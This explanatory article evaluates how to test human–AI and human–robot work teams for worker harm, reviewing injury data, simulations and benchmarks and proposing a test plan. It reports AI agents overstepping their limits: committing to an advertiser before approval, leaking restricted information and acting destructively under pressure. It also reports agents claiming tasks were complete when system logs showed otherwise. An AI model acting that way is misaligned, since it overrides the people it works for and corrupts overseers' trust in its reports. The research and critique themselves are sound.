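Even these figures are optimistic. If new software reduced injuries by 35% at the site with 1,400 workers, random variation would mask the improvement about half the time. If the flow of pods there increased by 25% and injuries rose in proportion, they would go from 63 to about 79, and nobody could distinguish that increase from a bad year.

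In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 17 years of data and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, and that using injury rates to compare companies, projects or teams is invalid in nearly every practical case. That seems right for a single team or a small site, but it goes too far for a company with hundreds of large warehouses, whose combined records could reveal quite a small change in the injury rate.

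### Late, relabelled and missing injuries

Strain injuries also appear late. If a site updates its software every two weeks and a picker's shoulder gives out after ten weeks, five updates could have contributed. An investigator going by the date of the injury would suspect the most recent one, which may have contributed least.

Changes in classification can make a record look better or worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new industry codes for its 2025 figures and advises caution in comparing them with earlier ones. It reports that cases in warehousing fell by 5.5% that year, from 77,000 to 72,800, while cases among couriers and messengers rose by 11.4%, from 67,500 to 75,200. The combined total rose by about 2%. Some large companies run both kinds of site, and Amazon once moved 393 of its sites from the warehousing category to the courier category. Anyone who tracks only the warehousing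 category could mistake such a move for an improvement in safety. Nothing suggests that a similar move explains the 2025 figures, which also aren't adjusted for growth in the courier workforce.

Some injuries are never recorded. Research by the Bureau of Labor Statistics confirmed that its survey undercounts injuries but did not establish by how much. According to OSHA, the survey and the site reports OSHA collects both depend on what employers write on the same forms, so comparing the two won't reveal injuries that employers left out. The American Public Health Association said in 2025 that most federal prevention efforts rely on under-reported or incomplete data, though it was promoting an article that presents OSHA's public records as a way to improve research.

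A steady undercount would matter less, since the records would still show a rise or fall in injuries. But the agents can affect reporting as well as injuries. Suppose a group of sites has 100 injuries a year and records 80 of them. New software raises the pace and injuries go up to 120, but workers now worry about falling behind and report only 60% of them. Recorded injuries fall by 10%, to 72, although actual injuries have risen by 20%.

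### Near misses

In a near miss, a person and a machine come dangerously close without touching. Sites can increasingly count near misses. In *Why AI Could Become Standard in Logistics Safety by 2030* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), Gary Ng predicts that AI will become a more common way to monitor how people and vehicles move through warehouses.

Near misses are useful to count because they are far more frequent than injuries. If cameras log 400 in one month and 345 in the next, that 14% drop is larger than chance would usually produce, so a site could detect a change of that size in weeks. Because near misses tend to cluster, the change would actually have to be somewhat larger than 14% to be distinguishable from chance.

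The number of near misses depends on the distance that counts as one, and on how often people and robots meet. A team can also have fewer near misses because it does less work. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) deals with this by comparing collisions with the number of parts the robots collect or deliver.

Adjusting collision counts for output is fair when comparing robots with one another, but it can mislead when a person is present. If a fleet doubles both its output and its collisions, its score stays the same, yet anyone working beside it faces twice as many collisions in a shift. Near misses per hour on the floor would be the better measure for a human coworker.

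Repetitive strain has no visible near misses, so the closest equivalent is a sign of overload that appears before any injury, such as a long stretch of picking without a pause.

### Simulated workers

A simulation can run thousands of shifts without hurting anyone, and it can model the human workers too. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) simulates a warehouse where human pickers load the robots and human packers unload them. A robot has to stand still until a worker arrives and finishes, and in a narrow aisle it blocks the other robots. In some scenarios, adding people in this way cut the output of standard planning methods to less than 10% of their own best, a drop that a simulation of robots alone would not have shown.

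The test can't detect harm to the workers, though. It scores plans on how many tasks the robots complete, and the only collisions it counts are between robots. A plan that sent robots close past pickers all day would score as well as one that kept the robots at a distance.

A hospital simulation comes much closer to measuring the work that agents create for people. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) replayed 33,079 recorded transport requests from a university hospital. Software assigned each request to either a robot or a transporter (a staff member who carries items). Each robot mission also created work for the staff it was meant to relieve, who had to load the robot, receive the goods and, after some trips, clean the robot.

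The main software rule forecast this extra work and tried to minimise late deliveries. Where the robots relied on transporters for help, 46% of their missions started when no transporter was free. When the researchers sent out about the same number of robots at random, the share was 18%. The rule used robots mostly when the queue was long and nobody had time to help them.

The simulation also showed that total staff time saved can be a misleading measure. When transporters gave all the support, the robots saved 4.7 minutes of staff time a day, but the work displaced as much of the transporters' other duties as when people carried everything. This was because the time wasn't saved when the transporters needed it.

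Siwek and Świetlicka then added a check that allowed a robot to go only if the staff it needed were free. Calls to staff fell from 6.5 a day to 3.6, and deliveries were less late on average. Most of that reduction in lateness came from using fewer robots, and sending no robots still gave the shortest delays. Robots handled less than 1% of requests with or without the check, so the results may not apply to a hospital that relies on them heavily.

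The comparison with random dispatch is worth copying. Without it, a rule can look considerate just because it uses fewer robots.

### Benchmarks for language-model agents

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how an office agent behaves around colleagues. It puts one agent into a simulated organisation for a working day. The 100 tasks include 482 coworkers, about five per task, each played by a language model with its own role and goals. The work itself is easy, but it is hard for the agent to know what it may decide, promise or share.

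The best model, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, passed 84.0% of tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 50.0% in all three. In one task, the agent, acting as a television programming director, had to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaced an advertiser's show. It did everything correctly in one attempt, but in the other two it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed.

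The model passed some tasks reliably, failed others on every attempt, and got mixed results on about a third. It passed about 68% of single attempts overall. If every task had carried the same risk of failure, it would have passed about 32% of tasks on all three attempts and 97% at least once. A single test run can't reveal which tasks get mixed results.

With more reasoning effort, agents failed to take required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. This is a bad sign for human coworkers, since protecting someone from overload often means not sending them the next item.

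CoworkerBench doesn't measure overload. Each turn by the agent takes 30 seconds of simulated time, while a coworker's turn takes none. An agent could send a colleague 40 messages and get 40 immediate replies, so no coworker can fall behind. The benchmark also places one agent among several people, so it doesn't test the reverse case of a reviewer who receives work from many agents.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) places an agent among other agents. It gave six models 210 tasks under 16 organisational conditions, which varied three influences on the agent being tested: how a simulated supervisor treated it, what other agents encouraged it to do, and what its long-term memory contained. Each influence could be positive, neutral or negative. For example, a negative supervisor demanded immediate progress and pushed the agent to skip approval, and negative peers treated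 shortcuts as normal.

The researchers recorded whether the agent disclosed restricted information, did something destructive, or delivered work that fell short of its instructions. It disclosed restricted information in 16.5% of the applicable runs with no negative influence, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three. The other two outcomes followed the same pattern. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third negative influence adds little new pressure and may conflict with the others, though they didn't test this explanation.

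The effects of good influences didn't simply add up either. When the agent's memory was hostile, adding a supportive supervisor and cautious peers raised disclosure by 9.5 points. Each model ran only once on each task in each condition, so the exact rates could change if the tests were repeated, but safeguards that work separately may not work when combined.

Workerville leaves out harm to other people at work. Luo and colleagues adapted a checklist of harmful employee behaviour but excluded its category for abuse against others, because their study concerns harm to the organisation. That category matters most for a mixed team. An agent that sent a tired reviewer 40 code changes at once would pass if it leaked nothing, damaged nothing and finished its task. An agent that held the changes back might do worse, because the checklist item behind the task-completion outcome includes slow work.

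A version for human coworkers could add a fourth outcome, such as whether the agent asks more of a person than they said they could handle, or keeps asking after they refuse. The simulated coworker would need a limited number of working minutes, so that each message used some of them up.

Few of these tests involve real people, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat and file access, and tried to make them fail. It presents eleven case studies but gives no overall score. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it was not. Tests of mixed teams should therefore take their data from system logs and the people involved, not from the agents' own reports.

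### A proposed test plan

This plan combines parts of these methods. It is not an established standard, and no one has validated it as a whole.

**Testers should compare one agent with the team on the same task.** *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on a planning task. No people worked with the agents. When a person does, testers should also keep the total amount of work the same, or they could mistake the effect of a heavier load for an effect of coordination. A single robot can't supply a picking station, so a warehouse would use the smallest fleet that can as its baseline.

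**Tests should vary the number of agents and the demand**, because a team that is harmless with two agents on a quiet day may exhaust people when more agents are added and demand rises. An office test might use one, two, four and eight agents, and send the human reviewer 60%, 80% and 95% of the work they can handle, for a total of 12 combinations.

**Measure the person's situation as well as the output.**

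| Measure | Picking station | Office reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Closest approach of each robot, and visits to the robots' area | Not relevant |
| Waiting work | Pods in the queue | Unreviewed items, and the age of the oldest |
| Rest | Free minutes per hour, and the longest stretch without a pause | The same, plus work outside normal hours |
| Reported strain | Soreness and tiredness at the end of the shift | Tiredness at the end of the day and week |
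| Output | Correct items picked | Items reviewed, and planted errors caught |

Testers should set the limits in advance, for example 12 free minutes an hour, and check that the measures work. Barres and colleagues deliberately made wrong versions of their tasks and confirmed that each failed the right checks. A warehouse could do the same in simulation by sending a station far too many pods and checking whether its measures detect the overload.

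Specific checks matter even if an AI does the grading. When Barres and colleagues asked five models only whether an agent had handled its day well, four of them flagged fewer than half of the runs that had failed the detailed checks.

**Testers should look at the worst runs as well as the mean.** Two fleets might both leave a picker an average of 12 free minutes an hour, but one might do so every day while the other leaves none on one day in ten. If one shift in twenty goes badly, testers need 59 shifts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. Across 12 combinations that makes 708 shifts, which is easy to simulate but impractical to run with people. Testers should therefore use simulation first to find the two or three worst combinations. Volunteers could then try those for short periods, with the right to stop at any time.

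**Each software update needs a new test.** The full plan would be too slow for a team that updates every week. Such a team could run the simulation on every update and add a trial with people only when an update changed the flow of work, its timing or the staffing. A year or more later, injury records from many sites would show whether the quick measures had predicted injuries.

### Objections to the plan

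Simulated workers may not behave like real ones. The hospital model's staff walk at the same average speed however long they have been working, and a modelled picker won't invent a quicker way to clear a jam. Language models can produce more varied behaviour, but they are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models playing customers with 451 real people. The models cooperated too readily and rarely showed frustration, which raised the agents' success rates. The best model scored 76.0 for resemblance to real users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

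The choice of model used to simulate people can also affect test results. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Barres and colleagues found no significant change when they swapped the model behind their simulated coworkers, so careful design may reduce the problem. But tests of the simulators can miss faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four sets of such tests all missed a simulated user that gave one agent kinder feedback, even though this changed the agents' ranking.

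One way to test a mixed team is to simulate it, after comparing simulated teams with real ones to see whether the simulation is reliable. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using a rescue exercise that real teams had carried out. A warehouse would need a similar comparison for tiredness and pace. Until then, simulation is better for rejecting an arrangement than for approving it. If an arrangement leaves a modelled worker no time to rest, it probably leaves a real one none either, but a good result could merely reflect that the modelled worker never tires.

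Developers may also tune a team to score well on the measures. A fleet manager that must keep the queue at a station short could hold pods round the corner, where they aren't counted. One that must provide 12 free minutes an hour could provide them as 36 gaps of 20 seconds, too short for much rest. Testers can make this harder by changing the scenarios, keeping some measures secret and asking workers whether the shift felt any easier. But an employer can't deliberately meet a limit it doesn't know about, so the limits should probably be public, and only the scenarios and some of the cross-checks secret.

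The most serious objection is that monitoring can add to the pressure it measures. A picker who already has to account for every scan may see a record of free minutes as another target, and New South Wales lists excessive monitoring among the risks of digital work systems. But much of the plan doesn't require watching the person. The fleet manager already logs when pods arrive and how many are waiting, and the robots' sensors can record distance without identifying anyone. Workers could report strain anonymously, and the employer could agree not to use any test data for discipline or targets. To find out whether the monitoring does harm, testers could use only the machine logs and the anonymous questionnaire on some shifts, and compare how tired people say they are on those shifts and on fully monitored ones.
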